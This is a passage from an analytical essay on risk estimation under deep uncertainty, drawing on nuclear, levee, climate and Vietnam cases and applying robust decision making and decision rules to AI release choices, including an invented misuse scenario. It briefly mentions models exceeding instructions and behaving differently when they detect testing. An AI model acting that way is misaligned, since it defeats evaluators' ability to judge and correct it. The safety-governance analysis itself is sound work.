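The NRC had not acted enough on that insight. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that its research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the findings on small leaks and human error. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that applicants for a reactor licence had to analyse only single failures and could ignore two systems failing independently. It also found that companies faced so many regulations that they concentrated on complying with them instead of on safety. The utility tended to treat passing the NRC's examination as proof its operators were properly trained, but the training simulator had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced during the accident.

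*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of radiation of that size. The match is poorer for core melts. US commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so at WASH-1400's predicted rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having seen one was about 2%. EPRI, an industry research institute, had argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-1400's results were optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and were probably pessimistic. Benjamin and colleagues later counted three accidents with core melts worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Two of them came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. This comparison is rough because WASH-1400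 covered American reactors, and one of the accidents was at Chernobyl, a Soviet plant of a different design. Still, an error of four to ten times is much smaller than the errors of the 1960s.

The method improved safety mainly by directing attention to important dangers. Bartel notes that the study also identified a complete loss of electrical power as one of these. The NRC adopted a rule on it in 1988, thirteen years after the study.

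### A missing scenario: Fukushima

A loss of power destroyed three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, after an earthquake cut the external power lines and a tsunami disabled most of the backup power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* traces the assumptions behind the plant's defences.

The designers of the Fukushima plant had assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a nearby port. They had no historical record of large tsunamis starting just offshore from the site, and took that as support for the low figure. In 2002, Japanese engineers published a standard method for reassessing tsunami heights, but it too assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima. In 2009, the plant's operator, TEPCO, used this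 method with newer data to raise its estimate to 6.1 metres, and lifted some pump motors. Better data could not correct the estimate much as long as the method excluded the most dangerous source of tsunamis.

Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO tried a government research body's model, which allowed for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima. The resulting tsunami would reach about 15 metres, similar to the one that struck in March 2011. TEPCO and the regulator decided the matter needed more study, and TEPCO joined other utilities in asking a professional society to review the models. The review was still under way when that tsunami struck. TEPCO had taken no interim measures in response to the estimate, such as protecting the emergency diesel generators from flooding, and the regulator had not required any.

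So the company had the scenario in its files, even though the design and the official method omitted it. The IAEA partly blames a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were already safe, which discouraged people from questioning their safety. In a 2014 report quoted by International House of Japan (2026), the US National Academies called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor.

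The plant's defences against shaking did much better because the engineers had built in generous margins. The ground motion also exceeded what the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. The engineers had not built in similar margins for flooding, where one wave could defeat several layers of defence at once.

### The wrong storm and the wrong soil: New Orleans

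The levees of New Orleans also had a numerical standard. After a hurricane flooded the city in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed the city's defences around the Standard Project Hurricane, the most severe storm it considered reasonably characteristic of the region. Meteorologists had defined this storm in 1959 from earlier records. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office described it as expected about once in 200 years. Even if that was correct, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years was 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

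Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the defences in August 2005. The Corps's official inquiry, by the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, found that the storm had exceeded the design conditions in some places. Most of the major breaches occurred when water flowed over levees and walls and eroded them. But four occurred before the water reached the top, because the foundations failed. The designers had overestimated the soil's strength. They also had not considered that a wall might lean under pressure and open a gap on its wet side, letting water push down into the ground beneath it.

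Some structures were also more than two feet lower than intended, because the land had sunk and builders had used outdated elevation data. The project was unfinished, and water coming through a low or weak section could flood areas behind much stronger ones. A figure such as "once in 200 years" described only the storm, so even a more accurate figure would not have revealed these weaknesses. Residents needed to know how likely the whole system was to fail. After the disaster, the inquiry simulated many different storms and combined the results with estimates of how each section of the defences would perform, which gave planners a more useful measure of the remaining risk.

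### When the tail decides: climate damage

Climate economists face a different problem. The worst outcomes may dominate their calculations even when nobody can show that the model is wrong. William Nordhaus's DICE model compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, and it usually calculates that damage along one central path. In the versions of the late 2000s, damage rose roughly with the square of the temperature increase, so even 10°C of warming reduced world output by only about a fifth. No observations support a figure for such extreme warming.

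Martin Weitzman challenged this approach in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. Suppose that the chance of damage greater than *x* is

P(*D* > *x*) = 1/*x*ᵃ, for *x* ≥ 1

If *a* is 2, doubling the size of the damage cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter. The range from *x* to 2*x* then adds twice as much to expected damage as the range from 2*x* to 4*x*, so the total is finite. If *a* is 1, the chance only halves with each doubling. Each of these ranges then adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a "fat tail".

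Weitzman argued that limited data produce fat tails. Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible warming as well as its most likely value, and a few observations cannot rule out a very wide spread. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, a small chance of near-total ruin can make the expected benefit of avoiding it infinite. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

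Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that this result holds only under special conditions. Besides fat tails, it requires people to place an unlimited value on avoiding ruin, which would commit society to paying almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid impact. When he tested DICE with extreme assumptions, economic catastrophe occurred only if temperatures were very sensitive to emissions, damage rose steeply with warming, and governments failed to respond with policy. In practice, governments could learn that warming was worse than expected and cut emissions faster.

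Nordhaus was right that an infinite value is a poor guide to policy. But Weitzman later said his main point was that the answer depends on assumptions about extremes that the data cannot settle, not that the value is infinite. Nordhaus's reply does not refute that point. His argument that we can learn as we go is also weaker where damage is hard to reverse or warning comes late. A cap on expected harm from AI would also depend on assumptions about extremes, even though the number of deaths has an upper limit.

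### Proxies in place of the goal: Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, US commanders could not judge who was winning by the movement of a front line, because there wasn't one. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and body counts became a leading measure of progress. The counts were unreliable because units had reason to report high numbers and some counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. For his 1977 book *The War Managers*, retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed US Army generals who had served in Vietnam. About 61% said the counts were often inflated, and only 2% considered them a valid measure of progress.

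Even accurate counts of enemy deaths would have been a poor guide. Pentagon analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore largely control its losses. North Vietnam was also willing to accept far more deaths than American planners had expected.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, introduced in 1967, was meant to measure control of South Vietnam's countryside. Each month, American advisers graded thousands of hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, and a computer combined the grades. In January 1968, officials reported that about 67% of the country's population lived in relatively secure areas. Within days, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, attacking cities and towns nationwide. Conditions in hamlets were a poor proxy for the enemy's ability to mount an offensive.

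Ben Connable argued in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a RAND study of such measures, that adding up local reports removes the context needed to interpret them. A fall in attacks might mean that the government had secured a district, or that insurgents controlled it so firmly that they had no need to attack. Connable recommended that commanders at each level explain in writing what the figures meant locally, and that these explanations stay attached to the data as it moved up the chain of command. Written judgements can be biased too, but a reader can at least see the reasoning. Still, political scientists have since used the hamlet grades to study where violence occurred, a more modest purpose than showing whether the United States was winning.

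### The same causes in AI release decisions

NASA treated each flight that survived O-ring erosion as a reason to fly again. An AI developer could reason similarly about models that exceed their instructions without causing serious harm. In some ways Anthropic is better placed than NASA was. It can examine millions of transcripts, where NASA had 24 flights, and it raised its risk rating after the cybersecurity incidents instead of being reassured by their limited damage. But the models' behaviour, like the erosion, was outside the design, and a developer that doesn't understand the cause can infer little from small consequences about the largest possible one.

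Commercial pressure on AI companies resembles the pressure of NASA's launch schedule. Feynman's example of the software testers suggests that companies can counter this pressure by making the people who look for faults independent of those who want to launch, and by investigating how earlier checks missed each fault found late. METR's reviews provide some of this independence.

TEPCO kept studying the 15-metre wave and waited for agreement when it could have put interim protection in place. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided that mistake in 2025 by adopting biology safeguards as a precaution.

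Proxies may be even less reliable for AI than they were for reactor operators, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Developers can make proxies less reliable still by training a model until it passes the test. Connable's advice applies fairly directly to AI, so evaluators should report what the model did and how they interpreted it alongside the score.

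The NRC's 1979 rule, which allowed relative comparisons but treated the total risk estimate as unreliable, is also useful. Testing one model with and without a safeguard can show whether the safeguard helps, even if nobody can estimate the yearly risk of catastrophe. Comparisons between models need more care. OpenAI's and AISI's tests for unauthorised attacks, for example, gave conflicting results.

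For dangers missing from the analysis, Benjamin and colleagues propose an explicit margin. They compared early and later failure rates for rockets and other systems, and found that unknown or underrated risks were commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. The ratio was about one for the Delta rocket, which used proven technology, and about nine for the Soviet Soyuz family, developed under extreme time pressure. If *K* is the estimated risk from known dangers, *m* is this ratio and *T* is the limit on total risk, the developer needs

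*K*(1 + *m*) ≤ *T*

With a limit of one in 1,000, the known dangers must contribute no more than one in 5,000 if the ratio is four, and no more than one in 10,000 if it is nine. In its August argument, Anthropic instead infers from the eight pathways it lists that the unlisted ones add little.

Nobody knows the right ratio for AI, and it can't be derived from figures based mostly on rockets. New technology and tight schedules would both suggest a ratio towards the higher end. Developers could start as Feynman did with the engines, by counting the serious problems that no test had covered and that came to light after each release. This count would be a minimum, because it would omit problems nobody had noticed. For example, the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have appeared in it for eleven months.

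## How does scenario discovery find the conditions in which a plan fails?

Developers set a margin for unknown dangers by multiplying an estimate of the known ones, so the margin does not help when their experts cannot agree on that estimate. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper, Bankes and others developed at RAND, starts from the plan instead. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it.

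### Forecasting first or testing the plan first

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the long voyage left time for analysis. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight could be worth.

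In 1993 Bankes distinguished two uses of models. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and, once validated, can be used in place of the real system. An exploratory model is run many times, and each run shows what would follow from a different set of assumptions. No single run is a forecast, but comparing them may show, for example, that a plan fails in almost every future where two particular things go wrong together.

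Analysts usually estimate the probability of each future first, then pick the option with the highest expected value. This works well when the estimates are good. When people dispute the estimates, they have to settle the forecast before they can compare the options, and opponents of a plan can attack its forecast without discussing the plan.

RDM lets people postpone that argument. Someone who expects severe droughts and someone who thinks they are unlikely can still agree that a plan would fail in one. They may then find a cheap improvement that both support. If they don't, they at least know which of their disagreements affects the decision.

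### From a list of uncertainties to a record of failures

An RDM study begins with the people who have to make or live with the decision. They list the uncertainties they cannot control, their options, how those options affect outcomes, and how they will measure success. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* lists uncertainties that include population and water-use rates, the climate, groundwater yields, and operating conditions in the river delta that supplies much of the region's imported water.

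The analysts then write the causal relations into a simulation and give each uncertain factor a range of plausible values. Each combination of values is one possible future. Six factors with ten values each make a million combinations, so analysts usually run only a sample. A common method is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there will be runs and takes one value from each slice. Even 200 runs then cover the whole range of each factor, though not every combination.

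Analysts run each option through every sampled future and mark where it fails. An option may fail by missing a fixed standard, such as a cost limit, or by having too much regret, which is the gap between what it yields in a future and what the best option would have yielded there. The choice of measure can change which option looks best, so the parties should agree on it at the start.

### Peeling away the successes

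The result is a long table of futures, some marked as failures. Scenario discovery searches for a few simple conditions that describe most of those failures. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

With two uncertain factors, such as rainfall and demand, each future is a point on a square. PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It tries removing a thin slice from each side, often the outermost 5% of the points still in the box, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining points. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut is so small that one poor choice does little damage. When the cuts stop helping, the program tries moving the edges outward in case it has trimmed too much. With thirty factors the steps are the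 same, but the box has thirty dimensions.

Lempert judges a box by its coverage, density and interpretability. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. A box is interpretable if it has few enough conditions for people to understand it.

Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 1,000 futures, a base rate of 12%. After about 38 cuts of 5%, PRIM has shrunk the box to 140 futures, and 96 of them are failures:

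Coverage = 96 / 120 = 80%

Density = 96 / 140 ≈ 69%

Outside the box, the plan fails in 24 of 860 futures, or about 3%. If the box is "rainfall falls by more than 12% and demand grows by more than 1.5% a year", the planners have a short description of the conditions in which their plan often fails. They could cut the box further, to 80 futures with 72 failures. That would give a density of 90%, but coverage would drop to 60%, leaving 48 failures outside the box. PRIM produces the whole series of boxes, and the analysts choose one. They can also set aside the futures in the first box and search the rest for another.

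The density of 69% is not the probability that the plan fails if those conditions come about, because the analysts chose the futures to cover what is plausible, without regard to how likely each one is. The search can also find patterns that arise only by chance in the sample, so a careful analyst repeats it on random subsets of the futures and checks whether the same conditions appear again.

At this point, the planners can consider how likely the conditions in the box are. Suppose a repair to the plan costs $10 million and would save $200 million if those conditions occurred. On average, the repair pays for itself if their chance is more than 5%, so the parties only have to agree on whether the chance is above 5%, not on its exact value. The planners then add one or more repairs and test the new plan in the same futures. They also look for futures outside the original sample in which it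 would fail.

### The Inland Empire study

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied about 800,000 people in Southern California and thought it might have to serve 300,000 more by 2025. It drew 56% of its water from the ground, imported 32% and recycled 1%. In its 2005 plan, it proposed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than sixfold within 20 years. The agency was confident that this would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not considered what would happen if the climate changed. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how a team there that included David Groves and Lempert tested the plan.

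The team adapted an existing simulator that tracks water through a region's supplies and uses. Climate scientists combined 21 global models, which projected summers 0.1 to 2°C warmer by 2030 and winter precipitation from 10% higher to 20% lower. They used these trends to generate hundreds of sequences of monthly weather. The RAND team also varied how soon the agency would reach its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain would seep into the ground, how much water new housing would use, how climate change would affect imports, and how much everything would cost.

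They counted the plan as failing if its cost exceeded $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the cost the agency could expect if its assumptions held. The total included the cost of shortages, which they priced at about two and a half times the current price of imported water. Because drier futures threatened the plan, they concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.

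Three conditions had to occur together to make failure likely: a large decline in precipitation, a strong effect of climate change on imports, and less rain seeping into the groundwater basin. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, reported that these conditions explained 70% of the failures (their coverage). Scenario discovery can add more when failures are rarer. This plan failed in 60% of the 200 futures, so even a box containing only failures would have been just 1.7 times as dense in failures as the whole set.

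The team then compared nine plans: the original, four that added improvements immediately, and four that let the agency act later. In the last four, the agency would track its average supply reserve over five years and invest in efficiency and storm-water capture if the reserve fell too low. Adding only this rule to the original plan cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010) reports a 72% reduction, and finds that also expanding a groundwater bank and speeding up recycling would eliminate more than 80% of the failures. Making every improvement at once eliminated almost all of them, but would have taken more staff time and political effort, which the simulation did not count.

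### What the agency made of it

The project also tested RDM against two other approaches. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents workshops in which the team presented ordinary scenarios, a probability forecast and an RDM analysis to the agency's staff, local officials and community representatives.

The forecast gave the plan only a 7% chance of a shortage if the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals. Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015) says the participants rejected this approach early on because they did not believe the probabilities. The 7% is consistent with the plan failing in 60% of RAND's futures, because RAND left out every future in which precipitation held steady or rose, did not weight the rest, and defined failure by a cost limit instead of the chance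 of a shortage.

Participants strongly agreed that scenario discovery gave results they could use in planning, but only somewhat agreed that the ordinary scenarios did. They strongly disagreed that scenario discovery was easy to explain to decision-makers. After a later workshop, 40% thought bad outcomes from climate change were more likely for the agency than they had thought before, and 75% had more confidence in its planners' ability to manage them. These answers show that RDM persuaded people, but that is weaker evidence that it works than a better water supply would be.

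It is hard to tell how much the analysis changed what the agency did. Lempert says it helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term. Stratus Consulting credits it with faster investment in recycled water and desalination, but reports that the additional analysis did not affect the agency's final decision. Richard Atwater, then the general manager, was unsure whether support for the plan had grown because of RDM's results or because a respected institute had led the discussions.

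The agency went back to ordinary scenario planning. RDM was expensive, and staff needed a consultant to explain the graphs. A more basic difficulty was that the analysts could not find a small set of threats when they extended the study to more than 2,000 futures with a wider range of conditions. If a plan can fail in many unrelated ways, no short description covers most of the failures, however good the search. General-purpose AI may often be like this, since people use one model for so many things.

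### An invented release decision

The following example and all its numbers are invented to show what the method would yield for an AI model. A company is considering a public release and worries that attackers will use the model for one kind of attack. Its staff cannot agree on the values of four factors, so they choose five possible values for each.

| Uncertain factor | Values tried |
|---|---|
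| Capable attackers who try to use the model | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1 in 256, 1 in 64, 1 in 16, 1 in 4, all |
| Help: chance of success the model adds, per attacker per month | 1 in 25,600, 1 in 6,400, 1 in 1,600, 1 in 400, 1 in 100 |
| Months until the company detects and stops the misuse | ½, 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The simulation is one line:

Added attacks = attackers × share past safeguards × added monthly chance × months

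The staff count the release as a failure in any future where the expected number of added successful attacks is 0.1 or more. In one future, a quarter of 20 attackers get past the safeguards, and each of those has an added 1 in 400 chance of success per month. If detection takes four months, the expected number is 0.05 and the release succeeds, but at eight months it reaches 0.1 and the release fails.

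Four factors with five values each make 625 futures, few enough to run them all. The release fails in 74. Peeling away one value at a time gives a series of boxes:

| Conditions | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 74 | 100% | 12% |
| Help at least 1 in 1,600; at least 1 in 16 get past safeguards | 225 | 72 | 97% | 32% |
| Help at least 1 in 400; at least 1 in 4 get past safeguards | 100 | 58 | 78% | 58% |
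| The same, and detection takes two months or more | 60 | 45 | 61% | 75% |

The staff might choose the box with 100 futures, because it has only two conditions and still covers most of the failures. It misses 16 failures in which help or safeguard failure is only moderate but the other factors are bad enough to compensate. A box limits each factor separately, so it describes such combinations poorly.

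Next they revise the plan. If closer monitoring guarantees detection within a month, failures drop from 74 to 37. If instead identity checks turn away three in four attackers, failures drop to 30. With both changes, nine failures remain, all in futures where the model gives the most help, the safeguards stop nobody, and at least 40 attackers try.

The company also knows to pay for a test of its safeguards. If skilled testers could establish that no more than 1 in 16 attackers would get past them, that would rule out 66 of the original plan's 74 failures. Learning that there were no more than 20 capable attackers would rule out only 47. After the release, the company would watch for successful attempts to get past the safeguards and for signs that the model helps attackers more than it did in testing.

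These results don't give the probability of an attack, because the share of futures in which the release fails depends on the values the staff chose. If they had left out the highest value for help, the release would have failed in 30 of 500 futures, or 6% instead of 12%, even though the actual risk would have been the same. The conditions the search finds also depend on the ranges. Help and safeguard failure stand out partly because their highest values are 256 times their lowest, while the other two factors vary only sixteenfold. If a range is wide because the staff don't know the true value, it is useful to learn that the decision depends on that factor, but they still have to choose the range. They can also choose one that is too narrow. The longest delay in this example is eight months, but Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without their filters for eleven months.

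### Models that nobody can test

Water planners can compare their simulations with measured flows, rainfall and demand. The Metropolitan Water District, which imports water for much of Southern California, had spent decades building its models before it used RDM in its 2010 plan. Brandon Goshi, one of its managers, told Stratus Consulting that starting from scratch would have been "incredibly labor intensive". Metropolitan had a better experience than the Inland Empire agency. Metropolitan's analysts ran many thousands of cases and found that climate change did not threaten the plan by itself, but did when combined with fast-growing demand or trouble with other supplies. They used such combinations as early warnings.

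No comparable model exists for most AI threats, and the nearest ones concern misuse. SaferAI's calculation for cyberattacks and Righetti's model of engineered epidemics already break the harm into factors. Analysts could run both models across a wide range of values for each factor instead of combining the estimates into one probability distribution. Mowshowitz and Anthropic could enter their disagreement about the accidental escape of a new pathogen into such a model as a range, and see whether it changes which safeguards are worth having. For loss of control and gradual disempowerment, researchers would first have to agree on which causal steps to simulate, or build several rival models.

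RDM's developers reply that a model can be useful without being able to predict. In 2000, Lempert and David Robalino published a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, using a simulation with 30 uncertain inputs. They ran it in 1,611 futures. All of them matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The simulation was nearly useless as a forecast, but it still showed that a tax alone did best only if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise, a tax combined with a subsidy did better. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that contradicted this conclusion, and it found none.

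This only partly supports the reply, because half a century of data had ruled out many absurd versions of that model, and a model of AI takeover has no such record to match. Building one can still make people write down their assumptions and show which ones a plan relies on. In the invented case, anyone who supports the original release plan has to believe that the AI model gives attackers little help, that the safeguards stop most of them, or that attackers are few and the company will catch them quickly. A careful reader could work this out on paper, because the case only multiplies four factors together. A computer search becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of factors that affect one another. The search still cannot find a failure that depends on something the modellers left out, which was also the weakness of Anthropic's list of eight pathways.

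In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied RDM to AI policy. He built an economic model and used it to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which differed in how fast automation spread and how much it raised productivity. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged improvements to work that machines already do. They differed in how much they encouraged machines to take over new tasks from people, and the best choice depended mainly on how hard those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread without incentives. Analysts can therefore apply the method to AI, but the results depend on how well the model represents an economy that does not yet exist.

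Others have recommended RDM without running it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' frameworks control individual releases well but prepare poorly for cases where prevention fails. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests RDM for deciding which emergency capabilities a government should build when it cannot afford them all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises officials to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". None of these works tests a decision to release a model.

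Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues find in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that few practitioners use such methods, even in the fields where they began, partly because the tools and guidance are scattered. AI developers would also have little time before each release. But they could build the simulation well in advance, since many of the same factors matter from one release to the next, and then use each new model's test results to narrow the ranges.

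## Which rule should choose when probabilities are unknown?

Scenario discovery can show a developer the conditions in which a release would go wrong, but someone must still decide whether to release. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018) observes that methods like RDM mainly help people set up a decision and often lack a clear rule for making it. Decision theorists have concentrated on such rules.

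Each decision rule uses a table in which each row is an option, each column is a possible future, and each cell is a payoff, a single number that combines benefits and harms. The table below describes a model whose danger nobody has managed to test. It is invented, as are the other release examples that follow.

| Option | Harmless | Harmful but recallable | Harmful and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
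| Release | 60 | −20 | −100 |
| Staged release | 45 | 4 | −40 |
| Hold back | 0 | −2 | −5 |

In a staged release, the company starts with a few vetted users. It earns less than it would from a full release if the model is harmless, but it can withdraw the model sooner if it is harmful. Withholding a harmful model still counts as a small loss, because someone might steal it.

### Four rules, one table

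Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of option *a* in future *s*, and *p*(*s*) the probability of that future. Under the expected-value rule, the company chooses the option with the highest

EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose the company's best guess is a 95% chance that the model is harmless, 4% that it is harmful but recallable and 1% that it is irreversibly harmful. Release then scores 0.95 × 60 − 0.04 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 55.2. Staged release scores 42.5 and holding back scores −0.1, so the company releases the model.

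This result holds even if the 1% is much too low. If the chance of recallable harm stays at 4%, release is the best option until the chance of irreversible harm reaches about 18%. Staged release is best from there to about 54%, and holding back is best above that. The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If the staff kept the original probabilities but decided that irreversible harm was a hundred times worse, they would multiply the last column by 100. Release would then score −43.8, and staged release would score highest at 2.9.

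The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed a rule in the 1940s that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, the company looks only at the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest:

max over *a* of [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

Holding the model back has a worst payoff of −5, compared with −100 and −40 for the other options, so a company that follows maximin holds it back. It would do the same if the payoff from a harmless release were 60 million instead of 60. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates this with a choice of envelopes. One holds $201 or $202. Another holds either $2 or one of several sums between about $100,000 and $500 million. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, because the second might hold only $2.

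Leonard Savage, a statistician, suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It relies on regret, which RDM analysts also use to judge plans:

*r*(*a*, *s*) = [ max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) ] − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Under minimax regret, the company chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoffs in the three futures are 60, 4 and −5, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Harmless | Recallable | Irreversible | Largest |
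|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 24 | 95 | 95 |
| Staged release | 15 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Hold back | 60 | 6 | 0 | 60 |

The company chooses staged release. Unlike maximin, this rule counts the benefits lost by holding back a harmless model.

The last of the four rules is satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for seeking a good enough result instead of the best one. The company sets a standard *t* and chooses the option that meets it in the most futures:

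max over *a* of [ number of futures in which *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t* ]

If the standard is 0, staged release meets it in two futures and the other options in one each. If the standard is −10, holding back meets it in all three futures, staged release in two and release in one. A company that insisted on a payoff of 50 would have to release, since no other option ever reaches that. The answer here depends on the standard, which *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, from the university course CEVE 421/521, calls "a value judgment".

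The four rules therefore support all three options, although nobody has changed a single payoff.

### When experts disagree about the probabilities

People often know something about the probabilities without agreeing on one set of them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for this case, maxmin expected utility. (Utility is the economist's word for a payoff measured by how much it matters to the decision-maker.) The company collects every set of probabilities it considers reasonable into a larger set *P*, works out each option's expected payoff under each, and judges the option by the lowest:

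max over *a* of [ min over *p* in *P* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

Suppose an optimist gives the three futures 95%, 4% and 1%, as before, and a pessimist gives them 60%, 10% and 30%.

| Option | Optimist | Pessimist | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 55.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 29.6 |
| Staged release | 42.5 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| Hold back | −0.1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Under maxmin expected utility, the company chooses staged release. If it averaged the two experts' estimates with equal weight, it would choose full release by a narrow margin.

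This rule becomes the expected-value rule when *P* contains only one set of probabilities. It becomes maximin when *P* contains every possible set, because one of those sets makes the worst future certain.

It also gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) raise this objection in *Tough enough?*, a study of the decision rules that go with RDM. Suppose one more expert puts the chance of irreversible harm at 60%, recallable harm at 10% and harmlessness at 30%. The lowest scores become −44 for release, −10.1 for staged release and −3.2 for holding back, so the company would hold back even if a hundred other experts sided with the optimist.

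More permissive and stricter rules have the same fault. If the company may choose any option that is best according to at least one expert, the optimist alone can justify full release. If an option has to be best according to every expert, the optimist and the pessimist together rule out all three options.

### A spoiler that changes the choice

Minimax regret has a defect that matters when drawing up a list of options. Suppose someone at the company adds a crash programme to the list, in which the company holds the model back and spends heavily on defences against similar models. The payoff is −100 if such models are harmless, −50 if their harm is recallable and 40 if it is irreversible.

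The best available payoff in the irreversible future rises from −5 to 40, so every other option's regret there rises by 45. The largest regret is now 140 for release, 80 for staged release, 60 for holding back and 160 for the crash programme. The company therefore switches from staged release to holding back, even though it has learned nothing new about the model and does not choose the crash programme.

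Such a choice violates a condition that economists call Sen's α, after Amartya Sen. Under this condition, an option that wins from a list should still win when a losing option is removed. Here, holding back wins from four options but loses to staged release once the crash programme is removed. Expected value and maximin both satisfy the condition, as does satisficing with a fixed standard. With a standard of 0, staged release meets it in two futures and the crash programme in only one, so staged release wins whether or not the crash programme is an option.

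Mogensen and Thorstad consider it a serious problem that adding a hopeless option can change how a regret rule ranks the others, because how people divide a plan into options is largely arbitrary. In a company, someone might also add a hopeless option on purpose. The developers of robust decision making (RDM) have defended regret on the grounds that decision-makers do not want to look foolish afterwards when their choice is compared with what they could have done. That is a real concern for a manager, but Mogensen and Thorstad give it much less weight than preventing hopeless options from changing the ranking.

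They also think regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every option would have zero regret, but the warming would still be a catastrophe. They therefore prefer a fixed standard to the regret measure that RDM analysts commonly use.

### How often the measures disagree

An author can invent a table in which the rules conflict as much as they like. To see how much the rules conflict in practice, McPhail, Maier and colleagues applied ten measures of robustness to three water problems in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). The first was how to add to the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 options and 125 futures. The second was when to release water from Lake Como, Italy, with 19 policies and 28 futures. The third was how to protect against floods on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part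 of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures.

They calculated how often each pair of measures agreed on how to rank two options. In this table, "average" means the average payoff with all futures counted equally, and "maximax" means judging an option by its best future.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
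| Minimax regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Outside Adelaide, the familiar cautious measures mostly agreed. They tend to agree when one option beats another in most futures, because the choice of which futures to count then makes little difference. Agreement was much lower for measures of the shape of the results, such as whether payoffs cluster around a peak. In Adelaide, one of those measures agreed with maximin on only 8% of pairs.

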